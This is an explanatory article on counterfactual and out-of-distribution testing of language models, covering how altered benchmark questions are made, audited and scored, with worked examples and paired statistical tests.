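# Counterfactual and Out-of-Distribution Tests of Language Model Robustness and Factual Consistency

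## What are counterfactual and out-of-distribution tests?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Counterfactual and out-of-distribution tests check whether a model that scores well on a benchmark still does well when the questions change. A counterfactual test compares a model's answers to the benchmark's original questions with its answers to deliberately altered versions of them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses material that differs systematically from what the model learned from. Researchers use both kinds of test because a model may answer a question correctly for a reason that will not carry over to the next question.

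### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark score is usually the proportion of correct answers, but readers want to know about an underlying ability, such as reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats such an ability as a construct, a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Any conclusion about the phenomenon has to be inferred from the metric, and that inference can be wrong. Of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered evidence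 that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

A benchmark score may not predict how a model performs on other questions, because a benchmark contains only a small sample of the questions its makers could have asked. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on AIME problems would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

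### Why held-out questions can mislead

Researchers usually test a machine learning model by splitting a dataset at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a pattern found throughout the dataset.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the problem with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned to classify the objects by position. At least three rules fitted the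 original pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and more pictures from the same source could not have distinguished between them. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In language, a shortcut is typically a surface cue, such as a word that happens to predict the answer.

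Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found cues of this kind in a task where a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and many produced contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never". A simple classifier that never saw the first sentence correctly labelled 67% of the test pairs in SNLI, one of the main datasets. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34.3%. The best of three much stronger models scored 93.4% on the pairs that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap is consistent with the model relying on cues, although pairs without an obvious cue may also be harder for other reasons.

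Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on answer choices without the questions, then tested it on held-out items. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions where guessing yields 25%, and 41% on the ten-choice MMLU-Pro, where guessing yields 10%. Testing on held-out items did not prevent this because they contained the same cues as the training items.

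These figures show that the cues exist, but not that a model uses them when it can see the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. A model that answers correctly without the question may also have inferred the answer by reasoning rather than from a superficial cue. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an item whose choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the other three do not degrade and infer that the question is about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both sorts of strategy in the written reasoning of recent models. To learn whether a particular model uses a cue, one therefore has to change the question and see what happens to the answer.

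Random splitting offers even less protection against contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Developers gather training text from the web, where benchmarks and their solutions are often published. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects in which a model must repair a reported fault. OpenAI had one model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, over 15 turns each. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmers' repair or word-for-word details of the problem statement. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the material, but it is harder to determine how much that raised their scores.

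An altered question can reveal a poor route to a right answer only if the alteration disrupts that route. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses "shortcut" to mean a solution that bypasses the derivation a problem calls for, by guessing or by numerical search, rather than reliance on a surface cue. One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, roughly 200,162, and tried nearby odd numbers until a product matched. The same search would work on a different 32-digit number, so changing the number would not expose it. On hard science and mathematics problems, AI judges attributed between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of a model's correct answers to such shortcuts, though the judges agreed with human experts only about three times in four.

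### The three kinds of variant

An altered version of an original item is a variant. A simple sum is enough to show the kinds.

| Version | Question | Correct answer | Kind of variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original item | There are 3 boxes with 12 pencils in each. How many pencils are there? | 36 | – |
| Paraphrase | Each of 3 boxes holds 12 pencils. What is the total number of pencils? | 36 | Meaning-preserving |
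| Distractor clause | There are 3 boxes with 12 pencils in each. Two of the boxes are red. How many pencils are there? | 36 | Meaning-preserving |
| Changed number | There are 4 boxes with 12 pencils in each. How many pencils are there? | 48 | Answer-changing |
| Changed rule | There are 3 boxes with 12 pencils in each. How many pencils are there? Write only the answer in base 9. | 40 | Premise-changing |

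A meaning-preserving variant is one whose correct answer must stay the same. The term is slightly loose for a distractor clause, an added statement that should not affect the answer, because the red boxes add information even though they do not change the total. An answer-changing variant makes a small edit that changes the correct answer. A contrast set, a small group of expert-edited variants of one original item, consists mostly of these. Tests need both kinds because a model that has memorised "36" for anything resembling this question will pass every paraphrase and fail only when the fourth box is added.

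A premise-changing variant replaces a familiar rule or fact with an unfamiliar one, and the model must work out what follows. For example, a question might ask for 12 times 3 with only the answer written in base 9, which counts in nines instead of tens. The product is thirty-six, which is four nines with nothing left over, so the answer is 40. The word "only" matters because without it a reader could take the 12 as a base-9 numeral too. The 12 would then stand for eleven, and three elevens make thirty-three, which is written 36 in base 9. The familiar answer would be correct under that reading, and the tester would mark sound reasoning as a failure. Variants therefore need a validity audit, a check that each one is clear, solvable and correctly labelled.

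Questions about facts can be varied in the same way. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" have the same answer, Canberra. Without a document to consult, a model must answer from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone. If the tester supplies a passage in which the Australian parliament has moved the capital to Adelaide, and asks what the capital is according to the passage, the correct answer is Adelaide. This item is a premise-changing variant. Without the words "according to the passage", a model could reasonably answer Canberra and say that the passage is mistaken.

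Testing on new material is a separate idea because it requires no original item to change. The tester might use a type of problem that was absent from the training data, or questions from after the training cutoff, the date after which those data contain little or nothing. New material usually differs from the old in several respects, including difficulty, so a lower score on it is harder to explain than a lower score on one of a pair of pencil questions, which isolates a single change. Some tests both change an original item and use new material, but a changed item, such as a paraphrase, can be ordinary text. What counts as new for a model trained on much of the web is also disputed.

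### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Suppose that four imaginary models answer four of the pencil questions.

| Model | Original (36) | Paraphrase (36) | Distractor clause (36) | 4 boxes (48) | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 36 | 36 | 48 | 4 |
| B | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 3 |
| C | 36 | 36 | 12 | 48 | 3 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

B and C have the same accuracy, or share of correct answers, but they make different mistakes. B repeats a familiar answer regardless of the number of boxes. C can multiply, but it subtracts the red boxes for no good reason.

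Consistency means giving answers that relate to each other as the variants require, whether or not those answers are true. B gives the same answer every time, which is inconsistent because a fourth box should raise the total. D is consistent because it gives the same answer to the three equivalent questions and raises it by a third when a fourth box is added. But all of D's answers are wrong, because it counts 10 per box instead of 12.

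Robustness means continuing to perform correctly after a change that should not affect correctness, and brittleness means failing to do so. Both depend on the type of change. B is robust to rewording but brittle when a number changes. C handles changed numbers but fails when an irrelevant clause is added. D is neither robust nor brittle on these items because it did not perform correctly on them to begin with.

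The term "factual consistency" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model's statements agree with one another across wordings or that they agree with a source text, and it is of little use unless the writer specifies which. A model that answers "Sydney" to both wordings of the Australian question is consistent across wordings but wrong. Given the passage about the move, a model that answers "Adelaide" is consistent with the source, although Adelaide is not Australia's real capital. The answer "Canberra" would be true but inconsistent with the source.

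### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" in at least three ways, and results in one sense do not transfer automatically to another.

In much work on language processing, a counterfactual is an edited version of an input, as in the pencil question with four boxes. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many studies of this type aim at robustness or at reducing bias rather than at studying causation, but that the loose use of the word can still mislead readers.

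In a second use, "counterfactual" describes a premise that is contrary to fact, or at least to custom. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treat a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under background conditions *w*, which they call a world. Going from three boxes to four changes only *x*, while asking for the answer in base 9 changes only *w* from its default. If a model has a general procedure for the task, and the two versions are about equally hard, it should do about as well in either world. A changed rule is not necessarily out of distribution. Wu and colleagues stress that base-9 addition is not a novel idea, and they do not guarantee that their altered conditions are missing from the training data.

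The third use comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, where a counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. As Vashishtha and colleagues describe it, answering takes three steps: infer the hidden conditions from the observed outcome (abduction), change the action while holding those conditions fixed (intervention), and compute the result (prediction). In one of their problems, catering trays for an office lunch cost $68 each, with a 14% discount on the food and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays came to $353.88, and the task is to work out what eleven would have cost. The food for six trays is $408, or $350.88 after the discount, which leaves $3.00 in fees, or $0.50 a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 for the discounted food and $5.50 in fees, a total of $648.78.

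The pencil problem has no such hidden quantity. Vashishtha and colleagues make the same objection to calling a change of number base counterfactual. Such a problem states everything needed to solve it, so in Pearl's scheme the change is only an intervention. The distinction affects scores. On their word problems, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 93.1% when told the hidden amount and 68.6% when it had to infer it. Some of that difference may come from the longer calculation in the second version rather than from the different type of question.

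A counterfactual in Pearl's sense also differs from a question about what else is likely to be true. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues use a classic example from philosophy. Given that Kennedy died, if Oswald did not shoot him, someone else did. But if Oswald *had not* shot him, and was acting alone, Kennedy would have lived. On their benchmark, models must rewrite 2,377 short scenarios to fit a change of the second kind, and leading models averaged 53.94%. In one scenario, a professor who usually has clear skies after listening to classical music drives in silence, and clouds roll in. When asked to rewrite the evening with music, Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared the sky, although music does not affect the weather.

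The senses of "counterfactual" are easily mixed. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines counterfactual reasoning in causal terms, yet one of its eleven datasets is arithmetic in a changed number base. From here on, "counterfactual tests" means tests that use edited inputs or contrary-to-fact premises. The term excludes Pearl's sense, and a model's failure to infer a hidden catering fee is not evidence that it would fail on a reworded question.

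## How are altered test questions made and checked?

To make a variant, a tester must alter a question and know the correct answer to the altered version. A paraphrase keeps the original answer. When an edit changes the answer, the new one may come from a person who reads the edited text, the designer of a template, or a language model. These three methods differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to produce.

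### Editing by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rewrite film reviews. A worker given a negative review had to make it positive, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% (mostly spam or reviews whose sentiment had not changed), and kept one revision for each of 2,440 reviews.

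Workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, where each pair is labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They changed only one sentence in each pair, making one version for each of the two labels the original did not have. Three other workers then checked each label, and the researchers settled any disagreements and discarded about 9% of the data.

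A simple word-counting classifier trained on 1,707 of the original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT, a 2018 language model further trained on the same reviews, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Its accuracy dropped more on the revised sentence pairs. After training on all of SNLI, it scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% when workers had revised the second sentence, and 54.3% when they had revised the first.

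Revising the first sentence is a severe test because it changes the answer but leaves the cues in the second sentence in place. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier that was given only the second sentence, and it was right on 69.0% of the original pairs. Its answer can't change when only the first sentence is revised, so it gets both revised versions wrong for every pair it originally got right. For every pair it originally got wrong, it gets exactly one of the two revised versions right. Its expected accuracy on the revised pairs is therefore half of the remaining 31%, or 15.5%, and its measured accuracy was 15.4%.

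In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had specialists edit the questions instead. They made contrast sets for ten datasets, covering tasks from grammar to statements about photographs, and for most of them the editors were the people who had built the dataset. They reasoned that these people know which abilities the dataset should test, and that this is hard to explain to crowd workers. The editors worked without looking at any model's answers, since that would have biased the edits towards one model's faults.

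A classifier in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and its decision boundary runs where the regions meet. Many different boundaries fit a dataset with systematic gaps, such as the pictures of stars and moons, and no one can fill every gap. Gardner and colleagues therefore take one test item *x* and sample inputs *x′* within a small distance of it, *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, most of which have a different correct answer. They rely on an expert's sense of what counts as a small edit instead of defining a formula for the distance between two sentences. If the model fails on these inputs, its boundary is wrong near *x*. Passing does not show that the boundary is right there, because an editor can try only a few of the possible nearby inputs.

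One of the ten tasks was parsing, in which a program works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" attaches to "talks". An editor changed the phrase to "with great urgency", which attaches to "demanded". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark got every attachment right in only 17.3% of these sets. Each phrase had only two reasonable attachments, so the parser was mostly choosing based on the words before the phrase rather than the words in it.

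Across the ten datasets, models at or near the state of the art at the time lost between 4.6 points (deciding whether an argument supports a claim) and 25.7 points (DROP, which has questions about numbers in a passage). To check whether the variants were simply harder, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and as many variants from each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, with the largest loss on Quoref, which tests who or what a phrase refers to. The model lost 15.1 points on Quoref, probably in part because the edited questions were harder or less clear. Some DROP edits also deliberately made questions harder by adding a reasoning step. But the model did better on those than on edits that swapped the order of events, so the extra steps cannot explain the whole loss.

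### Templates and rules

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool modelled on how engineers test programs. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each.

A minimum functionality test uses simple invented sentences with known answers. The tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot, and a program produces every combination. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things make 1,000 sentences. An invariance test alters existing text in a way that should not change the answer. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers before and after the change,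 so they also work on unlabelled text.

In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on three commercial services that rate text as positive, negative or neutral.

| Type of test | Example | Expected result | Failures: Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
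| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Same rating | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | Rating does not become more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose tests with high failure rates for the table, so it does not show how the services usually perform. It shows faults that ordinary testing can miss. BERT, for example, failed simple negation tests even though it was right on 91.5% of the negated sentences in its usual validation set. Some of these faults have since become rarer in strong models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added spelling mistakes and other noise to school-mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini did no worse on these than on the originals, but the much smaller phi4-mini lost a good deal of accuracy.

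A mistake in a template can recur in many of the questions generated from it. In one of CheckList's reading tests, the passage states that Victoria and Alex are friends and that "her mom is an agent", and the question is whose mother is an agent. The expected answer is Victoria, so the test counted BERT's answer, Alex, as a failure. But Alex can also be a woman's name, in which case the question has no definite answer. The same problem arises whenever the program picks a name that both men and women use. Ambiguous names probably don't explain the whole result, though, because BERT failed every case in this test.

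Templates are safest where a program can calculate the new answer, as in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems with changeable names and numbers. Templates for ordinary prose take a lot of work to design. *AutoTestForge* (2025) describes this as a weakness of CheckList and lists later tools that use language models to do some of the work.

### Edits written by a language model

A language model can produce thousands of variants quickly, but many are faulty, so testers put them through a loop of generating, filtering and judging. Golsefid's study is a recent example:

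1. **Generate.** A model receives one of 100 school-mathematics problems with an instruction to change it in a particular way, for instance by rewording it or adding irrelevant sentences. It makes several attempts at different settings of randomness.
2. **Filter.** A program checks that the numbers needed for the answer are still there. For most kinds of change, a language model also checks that the new text entails the original, meaning that if the new text is true, the original must be too.
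3. **Judge.** A language model checks what the filters cannot, such as whether the added sentences really are irrelevant.

Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (78.9%) passed.

The judging step matters because the filters let some bad edits through. For example, if a model adds "Ana takes five of them away" to the problem about 3 boxes with 12 pencils in each, the original numbers remain and the new text still entails that there were 3 boxes of 12. But the answer changes from 36 to 31, and only the judge can catch this. Golsefid acknowledges that the judge may be wrong and that people should check a sample of its decisions.

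Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, measured how much the choice of judge affects the results. Five language models edited news items, film reviews and SNLI pairs so that the correct label would change. Judge models then labelled the edited texts, and an edit counted as a valid flip if the judge's label differed from the original. The researchers also recruited 90 people to label a sample. The table gives the results for one editing model, Qwen2.5-14B, using one of the two editing methods. Within each row, the seven judges and the people assessed edits of the same 45 items.

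| Task | Valid flips according to seven judge models | Valid flips according to people |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 27% to 71% | 84% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 87% to 98% | 58% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 58% to 91% | 100% |

The judges undercounted valid edits on two tasks and overcounted them on the third, so no fixed adjustment would correct their figures. Higher accuracy on the ordinary task did not make judges more reliable either. The classifiers trained on the news dataset were the most accurate on unedited news, yet they produced the two lowest figures for that task. Judges that came from a different model family than the editor and had no special training on the dataset were closest to people overall, but even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 points on average.

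The human labels are imperfect. Agreement between annotators was moderate, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the 100% for sentence pairs is partly due to people reacting to inserted keywords. Some edits had no clear label. A model asked to turn a baseball report into business news wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters". The text still names two baseball teams and the score, and a judge model went back and forth between sports and business before choosing business. Ambiguous questions like this should not be in a test, whichever label the judge chooses.

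Editing in several languages brings further errors. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three models edit texts in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Each model picked out the words that mattered most for the label, found replacements pointing to another label, and substituted them. Four kinds of error recurred:

- **Copying.** The model returned the original text unchanged. This happened in 6.7% of edits on a topic-classification task and 2.1% on an inference task.
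- **Bare negation.** The model inserted a word such as "not", which often left the correct label as it was.
- **Inconsistency.** The new text contradicted itself, for example by stating that an event took place and that it was prohibited.
- **Wrong language.** Asked for Arabic or Swahili, the model frequently wrote English.

Editing in English and then translating had mixed results. For Swahili inference pairs edited by Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the flip rate from 34.4% to 44.8% but lowered similarity to the original text from 0.89 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

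The flip rate in this second study is the share of edits that changed a multilingual BERT model's prediction. It does not measure whether the correct label changed. On the topic task, edits often changed the prediction while the true topic stayed the same. A tester who assumed that the correct label had changed whenever the prediction did would give those items the wrong answer key and mark down models that answered correctly.

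### The validity audit

An audit checks each variant, or a sample of them, against four questions.

The simplest way to check that an altered question still has a definite answer is to have someone solve it without seeing the answer key. The original question should be checked too, because any mistake in it carries over to every variant. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of altered French questions, had two language models check each original question and its reference answer before the variants. Edited passages should also be checked for traces of the old answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) replaced the answers in a set of passages, but an audit found that some passages still contained parts of the original answer, such as a surname. The researchers then added an automatic filter and replaced 39 questions.

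To check that only the intended feature changed, an auditor compares the two versions for differences in length, difficulty, style and content. Some differences are easy to miss by eye. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both sets had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so sentiment alone could not separate them, and the editing must have introduced some other difference. That difference does not invalidate the revisions, but it could partly explain a lower score on them.

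People can usually tell whether an altered question is worded naturally. The common automatic measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts each successive piece of text well. Perplexity can pick out garbled sentences within one language, but it is a poor guide across languages, because models split words into more pieces in some languages than in others, and the later pieces of a word are easy to predict. Grammatical nonsense can also have low perplexity.

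At least two people should label the same altered questions separately, without seeing the intended answer or each other's labels. Raw agreement is misleading when there are few labels to choose from, so auditors often report Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In one check for *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), two rounds of human labelling agreed on 88% of items, with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that about 48% agreement was expected by chance. The annotators in *Truth or Twist?* had a lower kappa of 0.55.

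Audits of model-written edits have given very different results. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, a model paraphrased written explanations, and people judged 36 of 50 paraphrases strictly valid, or 43 on a more lenient standard. In *FaithformBench* (2026), a model introduced errors into 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning, and AI judges found 97.8% of the edits effective. The audits differed in both the type of edit and the judges, so neither figure can replace an audit of a new test.

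Even a small share of invalid variants can make a model look weaker than it is. In *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), a model lengthened multiple-choice questions with distracting material meant to leave the answer unchanged. Human checkers judged that the answer had stayed the same in 99.0% of sampled questions from TruthfulQA but only 91.0% from CommonsenseQA. If the answer did change in the other 9% and the key still lists the old one, a model that answers every question correctly will score 91%. Testers can check whether such errors matter by removing the suspect items and rescoring. *FaithformBench* did this, and no model's main score changed by more than 0.01.

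### Cost, coverage and error

Human editing is fairly cheap. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 on about 11,500 revised items, or under a dollar each. Gardner and colleagues' experts needed one to three minutes for most edits, though a parsing example took fifteen. But coverage is limited, because a set of human edits includes only the changes that a few people thought of making. Two workers who revised the same film review changed largely different words. On average, only about a quarter of the positions that either of them edited were edited by both.

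Templates let people produce far more test cases with the same effort. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to test a model. Participants working unaided wrote 5.8 tests on average, with about 7 cases each. Those given CheckList's list of abilities and its templates wrote 13.5 tests, with 198 cases each, and found nearly three times as many significant faults. However, because the 198 cases share a sentence pattern, they are much weaker evidence than 198 unrelated questions would be.

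Language models can write altered questions quickly, so most of the work is now in checking them. Gardner and colleagues objected in 2020 that a program able to change a question's correct answer would usually need to be able to do the task already. Current models can do many of these tasks, but the objection still applies. A filter that keeps only the variants a judge model can label with confidence will tend to discard the ones models find hard, which are the most useful for testing. This is less of a problem for rewording and distractor clauses, because the original answer stays correct. When a change alters the answer, it is safer to get the new answer from a calculation or a human reader.

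Some procedures combine model and human checks so that people review only a small share of the questions. For *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, two models screened all 4,200 groups of questions, each with an original and two variants. Three professional annotators then reviewed 26 groups for which one model's check had failed or come back unusable, plus a random 5% of all groups, and the team replaced four groups. The random sample is essential because reviewing only flagged groups would never uncover a mistake that both models had missed.

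## How is consistency scored, and when is a difference more than noise?

Once the variants have passed an audit, the tester runs the model on both versions of every item and scores the answers. The common scores can give very different impressions of the same answers. The tester must also check whether a gap between the two versions could be due to chance.

### Three scores

Suppose that a model answers 100 original items and one meaning-preserving variant of each. It gets 90 originals and 86 variants right.

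| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The paired accuracy drop is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on their variants. If *L* of *n* items are lost (answered correctly only in the original form) and *G* are gained (answered correctly only in the altered form), the drop is (*L* − *G*)/*n*. Here it is (7 − 3)/100, or 4 percentage points.

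The flip rate is *F*/*n*, where *F* is the number of items on which the answer changes. At least 10 answers changed here. The model also got 7 items wrong both times, and each of these counts as a change if the two wrong answers differ, so the flip rate is between 10% and 17%.

All-variants accuracy is *C*/*m*, where *m* is the number of families (an original item and its variants) and *C* is the number of families in which the model answers every version correctly. Here it is 83%.

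Gains cancel losses in the accuracy drop. A model that goes from right to wrong on 20 of 100 items and from wrong to right on 20 others shows no drop, although it has changed its answer on at least 40.

The flip rate counts those changes but ignores their direction, and three of the flips in the example are corrections. *Are You Sure?* (2023), which challenged models on answers they had just given, therefore reported separate flip rates for initially right and initially wrong answers. In the example these are 7 out of 90 (8%) and at least 3 out of 10 (30%). When a variant changes the correct answer, a low flip rate is a bad sign, since a model that still answers 36 after a fourth box of pencils is added gets a flip rate of zero despite being wrong.

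A model can also have a low flip rate because it keeps choosing the same wrong option. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotated the options of multiple-choice questions so that each option appeared once under every letter, and ran 41 openly available models on 12 benchmarks. They counted a flip when the model chose a different option, regardless of its letter, so a model that always picked A flipped on every question. One remedy is to ask each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then choose the option with the highest combined probability. This removed about a third of the flips, but partly by giving the same wrong answer consistently.

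Ok and colleagues also show that accuracy limits the flip rate. A question that flips must be answered wrongly in at least one of its *K* orderings, so with average accuracy *A* the flip rate cannot exceed *K*(1 − *A*). A model that is 95% accurate over four orderings can flip on at most 20% of questions. In their data, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

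All-variants accuracy doesn't distinguish ignorance from inconsistency. A model that fails every version of the question in 17 of 100 families scores 83%, and so does a model that fails only one version in each of those 17. The score also depends on family size, because adding a version can never raise it. The same is true of the share of questions that get one consistent answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that this share fell steadily as the number of paraphrases went from none to five, and took this as a sign that paraphrasing confuses models. But asking an unchanged question six times would produce a similar decline if the model's answers varied between runs.

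Some apparent flips come from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that scores varied much less across paraphrased prompts when a language model judged whether each answer was correct. Even for two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was then under 2 points. The paper concludes that the scoring methods had produced the variability. That is a strong conclusion, but the result is a good reason to read a sample of the "flipped" answers before counting them.

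### Is a drop of 4 points real?

McNemar's test is the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes it as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of each item. It uses only the items whose correctness changed, because the 83 that the model got right both times and the 7 it got wrong both times don't show which version it does better on.

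If the alteration made no difference to accuracy, each of the ten changed items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like ten tosses of a fair coin. The chance of seven or more losses is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 0.172. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a *p*-value of 0.34. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur in about a third of such tests even if the alteration had no effect on accuracy. With ten changed items, at least nine would have to change in the same direction for *p* to fall below the conventional 0.05.

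The test also has a large-sample version, but *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) advises using it only with at least 25 changed items. The exact version tends to give *p*-values that are too large in small samples. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) prefers a compromise, the mid-*p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives *p* = 0.23, so the conclusion is the same.

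Now suppose the test had 1,000 independent items, with 70 lost and 30 gained. The accuracies and the drop are the same as before, but *p* is about 0.00008. This is strong evidence that the model does worse on the variants, though the cause could be that they are harder, less clear or less familiar.

A confidence interval is often more useful than a *p*-value because it gives the range of drops that fit the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating it from the difference on each question. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value, is about √([(*L* + *G*)/*n* − ((*L* − *G*)/*n*)²]/*n*). For the 100 items it is 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a drop of 10. A 10-point drop would matter a good deal, so the test has not shown that the model is robust. For 1,000 items the interval is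 a drop of 2 to 6 points.

Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would raise the standard error for 100 items to 4.6 points, because it ignores that the same questions are easy or hard in both versions. Pairing also reduces the number of items needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point drop when a tenth of the items change, a tester needs about 490 pairs, compared with roughly 1,030 items in each of two separate sets. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar reduction across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, with the paired test needing fewer items by a median factor of 2.15.

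### Fifty variants of one template

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but variants made from one template are not. A model that misinterprets the template's wording may fail all fifty variants for that reason, and the fifty results then provide little more evidence than one. This problem is part of the statistical dispute over GSM-Symbolic.

Extra variants of a template add less information when their results are more strongly correlated. With *m* variants per template and a correlation of *ρ* between results from the same template, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for the same number of independent questions. For example, 1,000 questions made from 20 templates, 50 from each, are equivalent to 1,000 independent questions if *ρ* is 0, about 170 if it is 0.1, and about 39 if it is 0.5.

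The effect can be large on real benchmarks. Miller ran Anthropic models on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, where the same 250 mathematics problems appear in ten languages, the standard error grew by a factor of 1.88. For RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the factor was 1.10.

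One remedy is to resample whole templates, a technique called bootstrapping. A program draws 20 templates at random from the 20 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others are missing. Each drawn template keeps all its variants. The program calculates the accuracy drop for this new set, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the drops. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions because the paraphrases of one question are not independent.

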